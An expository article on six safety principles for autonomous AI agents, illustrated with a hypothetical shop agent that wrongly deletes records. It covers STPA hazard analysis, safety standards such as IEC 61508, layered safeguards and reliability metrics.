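# Safety Principles for Autonomous AI Systems: Reliability, Robustness, Monitorability, Intervenability, Containment and Reversibility

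## What the six principles mean and where they come from

Engineers, standards bodies and regulators commonly ask for six properties in an AI system that acts on its own. Reliability means that it works consistently, and robustness means that it keeps working when conditions turn bad. Containment limits its access to what its task needs. Monitorability lets people see what it is doing, intervenability lets them stop it, and reversibility lets them undo its effects. Most of these terms are older than today's AI. They come from fields that dealt with ordinary programs failing or leaking data, and they keep some of their earlier meanings.

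### The parts of an autonomous AI system

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) uses a robot vacuum cleaner to explain autonomy. The white paper comes from RAIN, a British research programme on robots for nuclear sites. An automatic cleaner follows the same path round the room whatever it meets. An adaptive cleaner spends longer on the dirtiest patch. An autonomous cleaner chooses what to do based on its own goals and its reading of the situation, so it could do either of these, or not clean at all because someone in the house is asleep.

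Most autonomous AI systems now entering use are agents, which pursue a task over several steps and act through software or machinery without approval of each step. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that nearly all agents share. The agent observes the current state, reasons about what to do, acts, adds the result to its memory, and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition.

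Four parts make this loop run. The model, usually a large language model, only produces text. The surrounding software feeds the model its inputs, keeps the memory and turns the model's text into actions. The tools are the outside programs the agent acts through, such as a database or a payment service, and each use of one is a tool call. The permissions determine what those tools will do for the agent. If a model with no tools wrote a disastrous command, the command would have no effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) identifies the ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. Al-Refai and colleagues add that errors can accumulate from one turn of the loop to the next.

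In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an agent for customer service. The agent handles 1,000 tasks a day with 20 tool calls each, or 20,000 calls a day. Twenty tasks a day end in an irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost within the time that matters. Most of these actions are refunds, which average $50. One task in 1,000, or one a day, goes wrong in a way worth stopping. Once in 100,000 tasks, or about every 100 days, the agent starts to wrongly delete customer records unless something prevents it.

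### One incident, six principles

Suppose a customer asks the shop to remove an old delivery address from her account. The agent writes a database command with too broad a condition, and the command starts deleting the records of every customer in her town. Each principle applies at a different point in this incident.

| Principle | Meaning | In the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system does its task correctly, time after time, under the conditions its owner has stated. | The agent removes the one address, as it does on every such request, and no incident begins. |
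| Robustness | The system keeps working correctly when conditions are worse than expected or someone attacks it. | The agent still removes only the address when the message is garbled, or when it hides an instruction to delete everything. |
| Containment | Limits outside the model bound what the system can reach, whatever it tries. | The agent's database account can change only the record of the customer it is serving, so the database refuses the command. |
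| Monitorability | People or programs watching the system can tell in time that something is going wrong. | A log shows each deletion as it happens, and an alarm sounds at the second customer. |
| Intervenability | An operator can stop the system or take over in time to prevent harm. | An employee halts the command partway and cuts off the agent's database access. |
| Reversibility | People can restore what the system changed, at acceptable cost and soon enough to matter. | The shop restores the lost records from a backup copy. |

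Some neighbouring rows are easy to confuse. Containment works even when nobody is watching, whereas intervention needs a person or program to notice a problem and respond. Monitorability alone doesn't prevent the loss of any records, so a shop with perfect logs and no stop button can only see exactly what it lost. Reversibility is nearly always partial. If the backup is an hour old, the shop recovers its customer records without the last hour's changes.

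### Where the words come from

Reliability comes from dependable computing, the study of how to build computers that people can justifiably trust. A joint committee began work on the field's vocabulary in 1980, and engineers still cite the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. The paper defines reliability as "continuity of correct service" and treats robustness as a secondary attribute, meaning dependability despite faults that originate outside the system.

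Their distinction between faults, errors and failures is as useful as their definitions. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure happens when that wrong state reaches the user as incorrect service. In the shop, the fault is some weakness in the model, the error is the overbroad command in the agent's plan, and the failure is the loss of records. Many errors never become failures, and much of safety engineering consists of catching errors before they do.

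The term "monitorability" comes from program verification, where it first described rules rather than systems. A monitor is a small program that watches another program run and checks it against a formal rule. On one widely used definition, a rule is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation of the run would let the monitor give a final verdict. "The agent never changes a record other than the current customer's" is monitorable because a single bad change would prove a violation. "The agent eventually answers every complaint" is not, because an unanswered complaint might still be answered later and a new complaint might always come in, so no finite log can show that the rule was kept or broken. If the rule sets a 24-hour deadline for each answer, a monitor can detect a breach as soon as the deadline passes. Researchers have proposed several definitions that disagree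 about particular rules, but on any of them, whether anyone can monitor an agent depends partly on how its owner words the requirement. The term now also covers whether an agent's actions, and the reasoning it writes down as it works, give watchers enough information to monitor it.

Containment comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) wanted to run an untrusted program on private data while preventing it from passing that data to anyone except its caller. He wrote that confinement is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone imposes on the program when it runs. Lampson was concerned with leaks, but for agents containment also covers what they can change, buy or delete. His point still applies, because training may make an agent less likely to attempt a mass deletion, but only the permissions and software around the agent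 can make the attempt fail.

Reversibility has less direct origins. AI researchers came to it by studying side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. A side effect that someone can undo is usually less serious than a permanent one. Dependable computing had an older, related idea called rollback, which returns a computer to a saved earlier state after an error. Avižienis and colleagues also mention software that wraps a program's actions so that it can undo them if necessary. But rollback restores only the computer's own state. It can bring back a deleted record, but it cannot take back a refund that has reached the customer's bank or an email that has reached its reader.

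### How ISO/IEC 25059 places two of the six

International standards bodies fitted this vocabulary into their existing scheme for ordinary software, which divides quality into characteristics such as reliability and security and subdivides each. ISO/IEC 25059 (ISO/IEC, 2023), the quality model for AI systems, adds robustness under reliability and intervenability under security.

Robustness there is the degree to which a system "can maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". Oddly, this is broader than reliability, the heading it sits under, which concerns only "specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time", in the wording that arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary for software architects, takes from the parent standard. No test covers "any circumstances", so whoever uses the definition has to name the circumstances that count. The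 phrase "its level" is also odd. ISO/IEC note that machine-learning systems usually make some errors, so the definition requires only that performance not drop. A shop agent that bungled one task in ten on both clear and garbled messages would count as perfectly robust, even though no shop would accept that error rate.

Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can step in "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". ISO/IEC list it under security, separately from user controllability, which they list under usability. If an agent is processing a return, the customer's ability to cancel halfway through is user controllability, while an employee's ability to cut the agent off is intervenability. Under the standard's explanatory clause, the operator must be able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one, so the definition includes monitorability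 without using the word. Security seems a poor category for intervenability, since an honest error needs stopping just as urgently as a break-in.

A second edition is in draft and ISO lists it as due to replace the 2023 text; arc42 already refers to a final draft. One version, which CEN, the European standards committee, circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, went to a vote ending on 12 March 2026. It keeps both definitions word for word and leaves intervenability under security. It adds safety as a characteristic separate from reliability, with entries such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning". It still has no entries named monitorability, containment or reversibility. The closest are probably hazard warning, operational constraint and recoverability.

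### Other ways to divide the ground

There is no standard list of safety principles. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation whose AI principles many governments have endorsed, covers much of the subject in a single principle. OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* says that systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, which covers both reliability and robustness. It also calls for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm, which extends intervenability over the system's whole life. Although a principle this broad is easy for governments to endorse, engineers can't test a system against it until someone breaks it into parts.

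The RAIN white paper organises the subject around what a developer must be able to demonstrate. Its seven recommendations include clear definitions of each task, requirements that an inspector can trace from the design into the finished system, and checks both before and during operation. A component called a "governor" combines containment and monitoring. It is a simpler program, easier to analyse, that sits between an unpredictable component and the rest of the system and checks that component's output. None of the seven recommendations concerns undoing an action, perhaps because a robot that drops something in a radioactive cell has few ways to reverse the mistake.

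Al-Refai and colleagues use five dimensions, merging robustness with reliability and adding privacy. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus has ten principles. The six used here leave out fairness, privacy and accountability, which matter for other reasons, but they closely follow the stages of an incident, from cause to repair. This suits someone who has to decide what to build.

### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

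Safety is not one of the six principles because it is their purpose. Avižienis and colleagues define it as the "absence of catastrophic consequences on the user(s) and the environment", and list it as a separate attribute from reliability. A system can have either one without the other.

A system can be reliable and unsafe because its instructions are bad. Suppose the shop tells its agent to delete the records of anyone who has bought nothing for two years, forgetting that some of those customers hold five-year warranties. The agent carries out the order flawlessly every time, and the flawlessness is what does the damage. Car engineers have a standard for hazards of this sort, Safety of the Intended Functionality, which covers harm that arises although no component has broken, for instance because the designers left a gap in what they specified. (On the stricter reading of Avižienis and colleagues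 the warranty deletions count as failures too, because a specification that misdescribes what the system is for doesn't excuse the result. The ISO wording, tied to specified functions, is where the two notions separate most cleanly.)

A reliable agent can also be unsafe, because a success rate gives a misspelt name and a lost database the same weight. An agent that mass-deletes customer records in one task out of 100,000 has an excellent success rate, but a shop that runs 1,000 tasks a day would still lose records about every hundred days.

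Conversely, an agent that hands every doubtful request to an employee may finish only half its tasks and harm nobody. Switching it off would be safer still in a shop, where customers can wait, but it may be unsafe to switch off a machine that is holding something up. Avižienis and colleagues list availability, the readiness to give correct service, among the attributes that conflict with safety and require a trade-off.

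### Preventing failure and limiting its consequences

Reliability and robustness prevent failures. The other four principles mainly limit the damage from a failure: containment restricts what it can affect, monitorability and intervenability shorten it, and reversibility allows some of the damage to be repaired afterwards. Researchers in dependable computing similarly distinguish fault prevention from fault tolerance. They also treat a component's failure as a fault in the larger system, which need not cause that system to fail. If the agent deletes a hundred records and the shop restores them before any customer notices, the agent's failure has not become a failure of the shop.

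A simple formula shows how the two groups combine. If the agent handles *n* tasks a day, each with a probability *p* of failing in some particular way, and such a failure costs *L* on average, then

expected loss per day = *n* × *p* × *L*.

Reliability and robustness lower *p*, and the remaining principles mostly lower *L*. For mass deletions, *n* × *p* is 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 0.01 a day. Cutting *p* to a tenth does as much good on average as cutting *L* to a tenth, but the cut in *L* is much easier to demonstrate. With *p* at one in a million, the shop would expect one mass deletion in 1,000 days, so confirming the improvement by waiting would take years of operation. An engineer can directly test whether the database blocks changes to a second customer's record.

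This is a strong reason to start with limits when failures are rare and severe, but prevention is still needed because some losses can't be remedied and remedies often expire. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives a hypothetical case in which a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices only after the refund deadline has passed.

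## Turning the principles into requirements for one system

Engineers can build and test a principle such as robustness or containment only after turning it into a set of requirements for a particular system. Safety engineers do this in a settled order. They state the operating domain, list the losses to avoid, and identify the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. Then they look for the actions that would cause each hazard, grade them by severity and likelihood, and assign safeguards. This order comes from industries such as aviation, chemicals and car making. Most of it carries over fairly easily to AI agents, though the grading is harder.

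### The operating domain

The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the owner intends the system to work. For the shop agent, this is routine customer requests. To handle them, it can look up orders, edit customer records, issue refunds and send emails. As before, it starts wrongly deleting customer records once in 100,000 tasks.

That rate holds only for the conditions that produced it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. The envelope covers the intended users, inputs and tools, the changes the owner expects, and the attacks the system has to face. They also say that evidence may lapse whenever someone changes the prompt, the model, a tool or a policy. If the shop's supplier swaps in a newer model, the shop no longer knows that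 its rate is one in 100,000, even if the new model is better at everything else.

The system also has to detect when it has left its domain. Al-Refai and colleagues take this requirement from ISO 21448, the car standard on Safety of the Intended Functionality, and pair it with a safe fallback. Nobody has tested the shop's agent on bulk changes, so if a business customer sends a spreadsheet of 400 accounts to update, the agent should pass the job to an employee.

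### Losses and hazards

The best-known method for the next steps is systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) presents it as a way to find problems that older methods miss because they mostly look for what could break. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked as designed. The landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, which engineers expected but had not written into the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

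Agents are prone to the same kind of accident, because tools that each work correctly can cause harm in combination. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for its user's medical appointment. The calendar and the email service both work correctly, but the agent names the treatment when it emails the user's colleagues to explain the change.

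STPA starts from losses, which are whatever the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable to lose. Doshi and colleagues identify them by asking what each group values and restating each answer as a loss. The shop's customers value their purchase history and warranties, so one loss is that records they rely on disappear. The shop values its money, so another is that it pays out money it does not owe.

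A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in its surroundings are bad enough. For wrongful deletion, the hazard might be "the database lacks records that their owner did not ask the shop to remove". A customer's boiler breaking that afternoon, when she needs her warranty, is a condition in the surroundings. The shop cannot prevent the breakdown, but it can do something about the missing record, so the analysis concentrates on hazards. "The model misreads the request" is one possible cause rather than a hazard, and writing it down too early tends to make analysts overlook other causes. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because it does not specify the dangerous condition, and suggest regrouping any list of more than seven to ten hazards.

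A hazard can be inverted to give a constraint. Here, the database must keep every record unless its owner has asked for removal. A constraint can also cover what happens if prevention fails. If records go missing, staff must find out and restore them before a customer needs them. These two constraints turn the six principles into requirements for the shop. The first requires reliability, robustness and containment, and the second requires monitorability, intervenability and reversibility. Neither specifies a solution, and Leveson and Thomas warn against choosing one this early because doing so may rule out a better one.

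### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

The analyst next draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers. In the shop, a manager sets the agent's permissions, employees can halt the agent, and the agent sends commands to the database. Each controller acts on its own picture of the levels below it and updates that picture from feedback. The agent's picture is whatever its current context contains about the customer and her records.

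According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways. The table applies them to two actions in the shop.

| Way of being unsafe | The agent deletes records | An employee halts the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking the action | The agent leaves an address in place after the customer has asked for its removal. | The employee does nothing while a wrongful deletion runs. |
| Taking the action | The agent deletes records of customers it is not serving. | The employee halts the agent after it has paid a refund but before it has logged the payment, and the next run pays again. |
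| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes an account before it has saved the open warranty elsewhere. | The employee halts the agent when most of the records have gone. |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | A deletion stops halfway and leaves orders without a customer. | The halt outlasts the deadline for customers' returns. |

The last row applies only to actions that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, but an analyst can still miss situations that belong in them. The right-hand column is easy to forget because people tend to treat a stop button as safe by definition.

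A full entry has five parts: who acts, which of the four ways applies, the action, the context and the hazard it leads to. The entry for the mass deletion is "the agent / gives / a delete command / while serving one customer, with a condition that matches others / missing records". The context matters most. Deleting records is part of the agent's job, so a rule against all deletion would be useless.

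STPA assumes the worst case. The shop cannot remove an entry from the list just because it has backups, since the backups may also have failed. The analyst judges later whether a safeguard is good enough, and needs the entry on the list to do so.

The final step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen and how a correct action could fail to take effect. Suppose an employee presses the halt button in time, but the database has already accepted the delete command and completes it. The halt must therefore reach the database as well as the agent, a requirement the shop might otherwise have missed. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a more formal way of building such scenarios is more repeatable and frequently catches flaws nobody knew about. However, it has more rules and takes longer to teach.

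Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method and refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops, so this is weaker evidence than an independent trial would be. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also notes that the use of STPA on advanced AI is recent. Having a language model draft the analysis introduces further hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a drafting tool, and one hazard it finds is that the tool could email a report with unresolved validation errors.

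### Rules that software can enforce

The requirement "Keep every record unless its owner has asked for removal" is still an English sentence, which a model may or may not follow. Doshi and colleagues translate such requirements into rules about which data may flow where and which tool calls must follow others. Software outside the agent then checks every call against these rules before it runs. Depending on the rule, the software always blocks a flow, requires it, permits it without asking, or permits it only after the user confirms. In the shop, it could block any delete command that touches a second customer and require a log entry after every refund.

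To test the idea, they wrote a formal model of the calendar agent and had a program search all its possible runs up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the search quickly found private data leaking into an email. Once the rules were added, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and leave the agent useful, but it doesn't yet show how a working product would behave, because the enforcement software had not been built. The rules also depend on correctly labelled data, since a record with the wrong owner's name would pass every check.

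### Grading severity and likelihood

STPA ranks problems by the losses they lead to and deliberately ignores how likely they are. A shop with a limited budget needs to consider both. Suppose the agent takes 20 irreversible actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, the same error rate as for its tasks in general. It then makes such an error about once in 50 days, usually at a cost of $50. It starts a wrongful mass deletion half as often, but a single one could lose the shop its customer base. The two errors differ far more in severity than in likelihood, so the deletion ranks much higher.

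ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades hazards in a more structured way. Engineers score each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from 1, for light or moderate injuries, to 3, for injuries likely to be fatal. Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. Controllability runs from 1, where nearly everyone could avoid the harm, to 3, where fewer than nine people in ten could. A table then converts the total score into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Full braking without cause on a motorway might score 3, 4 and 3, for a total of 10 and a level of D. If most drivers behind could avoid a collision, the controllability score would fall to 2 and the level to C.

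The level deliberately does not depend on the component's own failure rate. It determines how much care the engineers must take to prevent the failure, and if it depended on the rate, they could take less care because of a hopeful guess.

The severity scale covers only injuries, so a deleted database would get no level. The other two scales still apply fairly well to the shop. The agent holds its deletion rights during every task, so exposure is as high as it can be. A database can erase many records in seconds, so an employee has little chance of stepping in. The shop can reduce exposure by withdrawing deletion rights from tasks that do not need them, and it can give employees more time to step in by delaying large deletions.

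The shop must also decide how much risk it will accept. Suppose its owner tolerates one loss of customer records in 30 years. The agent starts a wrongful deletion every 100 days, or about 110 times in 30 years. Only one of these may succeed, so the safeguards must reduce the risk by a factor of about 110.

### Integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for cars. IEC 61508 deals with safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. Each function gets a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail. The limits below come from Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, with a conversion to years added.

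| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

A function is low-demand if it has to act no more than once a year, though the limit also depends on how often engineers test it. The shop's safeguards have to act 3.65 times a year, so the high-demand column applies. One loss in 30 years is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ losses an hour, which falls in level 1. Using the low-demand column by mistake would give level 2, because the safeguards are allowed to miss one deletion in 110, or 0.9%.

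The two answers differ because the hourly figures suit a device that works until it breaks. The shop's safeguards will let some deletions through even when nothing has broken, so the share of those deletions they miss is the more useful number, whatever level the standard would assign.

A shop doesn't have to follow IEC 61508, which is mainly about harm to people and the environment. But the draft scope in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, published by the British standards body BSI, allows the standard to be used where a failure would have serious economic consequences. The scope leaves the choice of safety integrity level for a particular industry to people who know it.

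### Where a learned model fits badly

Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets its target, because parts wear out at known rates. All software failures are what Rausand calls systematic failures. They have a definite cause, such as a design mistake, and stop only when someone changes the design or the way people make or use the system. In a draft of the standard's first edition, IEC (1997) accepted that nobody could calculate whether such failures met the numerical targets, and that people would have to rely on judgement. For software, the standard therefore prescribes ways of working, such as reviews and tests, which become stricter as the level rises.

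A learned model undermines these as well. It has no complete specification to trace, and no reviewer can read its billions of parameters as a design. It gives some wrong answers even when nothing in it is defective. When a supplier retrains it, any part of its behaviour may change, so reviewers have no small repair to inspect.

Leveson and Thomas go further and reject probabilities for software altogether, because software does not fail at random. This is too strong for the shop agent. Customers' messages vary and a language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so wrongful deletions do occur at some rate over many ordinary tasks. Their objection is stronger when conditions change. An update can suddenly shift the rate, and a person who finds a message that triggers a deletion can send it every day. A figure of one in 100,000 is therefore a reasonable basis for planning against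 accidents, but not against attackers.

Even if the rate is accurate, it is too high for the agent to act as its own safeguard. One start in 100 days is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, roughly 40 times the upper limit for level 1. Under IEC's draft, if an owner claims that the ordinary control system fails less than once in 100,000 hours, that system must meet the requirements of the matching level. The shop makes no such claim for its agent, so it can treat the agent as an ordinary, fallible controller and put its effort into the safeguards around it.

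The standards bodies are moving towards a similar division of labour. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I under the existing safety standards. Class II falls outside those standards, but other known methods can compensate. No adequate methods exist yet for class III. A large language model that can freely choose its tool calls probably belongs in class III, although this is debatable under TR 5469.

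TR 5469 is a technical report and imposes no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, will. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's notice for Part 1, lists requirements for the same three uses, and engineers are to apply these requirements together with existing safety standards. Part 3 will give worked examples, and ISO/IEC closed a committee vote on it on 11 April 2026. The third edition of IEC 61508 builds on this work. In BSI's draft scope, the standard covers class I directly and class II only in combination with TS 22440. It lets engineers give an integrity level to the hardware that runs a class III model, but that level does not cover the model's behavior. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

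The second use in TR 5469 is the practical one for the shop. The shop can assign the agent no level and build conventional safeguards that engineers know how to assess.

### How much several safeguards add up to

Suppose the shop installs a filter that inspects each database command before it runs, and a monitor that cuts off the agent's access when records start to disappear. Each misses 10% of wrongful deletions. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of wrongful deletions. The safeguards then reduce the risk by a factor of 100, and the shop can expect one loss about every 27 years, just short of its target.

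The misses may well be related. Perhaps both programs learn which customer the agent is serving from the same field, and the agent fills in that field. When it enters the wrong customer, both approve the deletion. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. If *q* is the share of deletions each safeguard misses and β is the fraction of those misses with a shared cause, then

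share that both miss = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)².

With *q* and β both at 0.1, this comes to 0.01 + 0.0081, or 0.0181. The safeguards now reduce the risk by a factor of only about 55, and the shop can expect a loss every 15 years. More than half of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

Adding a third program that reads the same field would raise the reduction only to about 93-fold. Adding more copies could never raise it above 100-fold, because they would all fail on the same 1%.

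IEC's draft therefore sets strict conditions for treating safeguards as independent. They must use different approaches and different technologies, share no parts or services whose failure could disable them all, share no operating or test procedures, and be physically separate. If the safeguards don't meet these conditions, the owner may instead show by analysis that joint failures are rare enough compared with the requirement. The shop could not show this, because its shared misses alone come to 1%, which exceeds its whole allowance of 0.9%. The conditions would also be hard to meet when one language model monitors another. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so one could not simply multiply their reliabilities.

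IEC (2010) offers a method for estimating the effect of common causes only for hardware, so the shop would have to measure that effect itself. It could plant 1,000 wrongful deletions in a copy of its database and count how many both programs miss. They would both miss about 10 if their misses were unrelated, and about 18 under the assumption made here. The trial would reveal only the shared causes that the planted cases trigger.

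Adding a weak safeguard that works on a different basis from the existing ones can help more than adding a strong one of the same kind. Suppose half of the wrongful deletions start in tasks that never needed deletion rights, such as questions about delivery times. The shop could sort tasks before the agent sees them and withhold deletion rights for those tasks. This stops only half of the wrongful deletions, but it does not depend on the field that misleads the other programs. If those programs perform as before on the remaining tasks, the share of wrongful deletions that gets through falls from 1.81% to about 0.9%, which brings the total reduction to a factor of 110.

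## Reliability: measuring how often the system fails

A reliability figure is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and the system's owner has to decide what counts as a failure and what counts as an attempt. Pan and colleagues would count an agent as reliable when it notices that it cannot support a conclusion and passes the case to a person. They would count a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning as a failure, which is stricter than most tests. An attempt can be a tool call, a task or a day, and the choice greatly affects how good the figure looks.

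### How small error rates compound

Suppose the shop agent gets each tool call right 99.9% of the time, and one bad call spoils the task. The chance of getting through all 20 calls is

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.980,

so the agent fails about 20 of its 1,000 tasks a day. (These are not the 20 tasks a day that end in an irreversible action. The two numbers just happen to match.) Most of the failures are minor, such as a customer being told the wrong delivery date, and about one a day is worth stopping.

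At the same rate per call, a task of 100 calls succeeds 90% of the time and a task of 1,000 calls only 37%. If the shop wanted the agent to fail only one task in 1,000, the agent could get at most one call in 20,000 wrong.

This arithmetic assumes that calls fail independently and that the agent never recovers. In practice, agents do recover. If an agent looks up the wrong order, sees a stranger's name and tries again, the error does no harm. An agent that caught half its errors this way would fail about ten tasks a day instead of 20. One error can also cause others. A wrong customer number in the second call may corrupt the next 18, which still counts as one failed task but makes the failure much worse.

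The rate per call also depends on the system around the model. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) argues that reliability depends mainly on how engineers arrange those surrounding parts. For instance, software can check the form of every call and send back a malformed one before it reaches a tool. This simple check removes a class of errors, but it can't catch a well-formed call that refunds the wrong person.

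### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, since 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Researchers write pass^k for the chance of succeeding on all of *k* attempts at the same task, and pass@k for the chance of succeeding on at least one. For this agent, pass@5 is 99.999%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test five drafts and keep the one that works. A shop usually gets one attempt per customer and sees the same kinds of request every day, so pass^k is more relevant to it.

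Testers estimate pass^k from repeated trials. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials at a task, the estimate in *WRIT* (2026) is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over the tasks, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With four successes in five trials, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. The matching estimate for pass@k, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out, is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

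The figure of 59% holds only if every task is equally hard. If the agent instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its average is still 90%, but its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task is also 90%. The shop would much prefer this agent, because the shop could find the tasks the agent always fails and give them to employees.

Real agents fall between the two. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model passed 19.3% of single runs across 87 tasks, and passed 13.8% of the tasks in all five runs. If every task had carried the same 19.3% chance of success, the agent would have passed only about 0.03% of them all five times, so the failures clustered heavily by task. Of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once, it passed only 12 every time. The same paper reran 50 tasks on which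 several agents already had recorded scores. Recorded successes tended to get worse on the rerun and recorded failures tended to get better, so the average barely changed. A team that retests its agent only on the tasks it failed will therefore see an improvement even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Twelve measures

The fullest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton University. It draws four dimensions of reliability, with twelve measures, from how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other industries judge their systems. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

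| Dimension | What the measures cover | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of actions and in cost | Outcome: the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness (3) | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase the request | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
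| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score combining the two | Combined (Brier) score: 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how bad the violations are | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × their average severity) |

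The outcome formula gives 1 to a task the agent always completes or always fails, and 0 to one it completes half the time. Four successes in five runs score only 0.36. Of the two agents with 90% accuracy described above, the first would score 0.64 and the second 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useless without the accuracy. Using five runs per task also makes the score somewhat too high. A task with a true success rate of one half scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs can never split evenly.

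The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%.

The predictability score from Rabanser and colleagues depends partly on accuracy. Suppose the shop agent states 98% confidence on every task and succeeds on 98% of them. Its confidence doesn't show which 20 tasks fail each day, yet its Brier score is 0.98. An agent that states 60% confidence on every task and succeeds on 60% of them is equally uninformative but scores 0.76. They also report the component measures separately. The measure that compares successes with failures is the most relevant for deciding which cases an employee should check.

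The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). It used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and code. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers and must leave the database in the right state. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Further runs used five rephrasings of each task (with typos and abbreviations), altered data formats, or injected faults such as timeouts and server errors.

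### What the tests found

Overall reliability improved only a little over these two years or so, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

Consistency was the weakest point. Agents often failed tasks they had shown they could do. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

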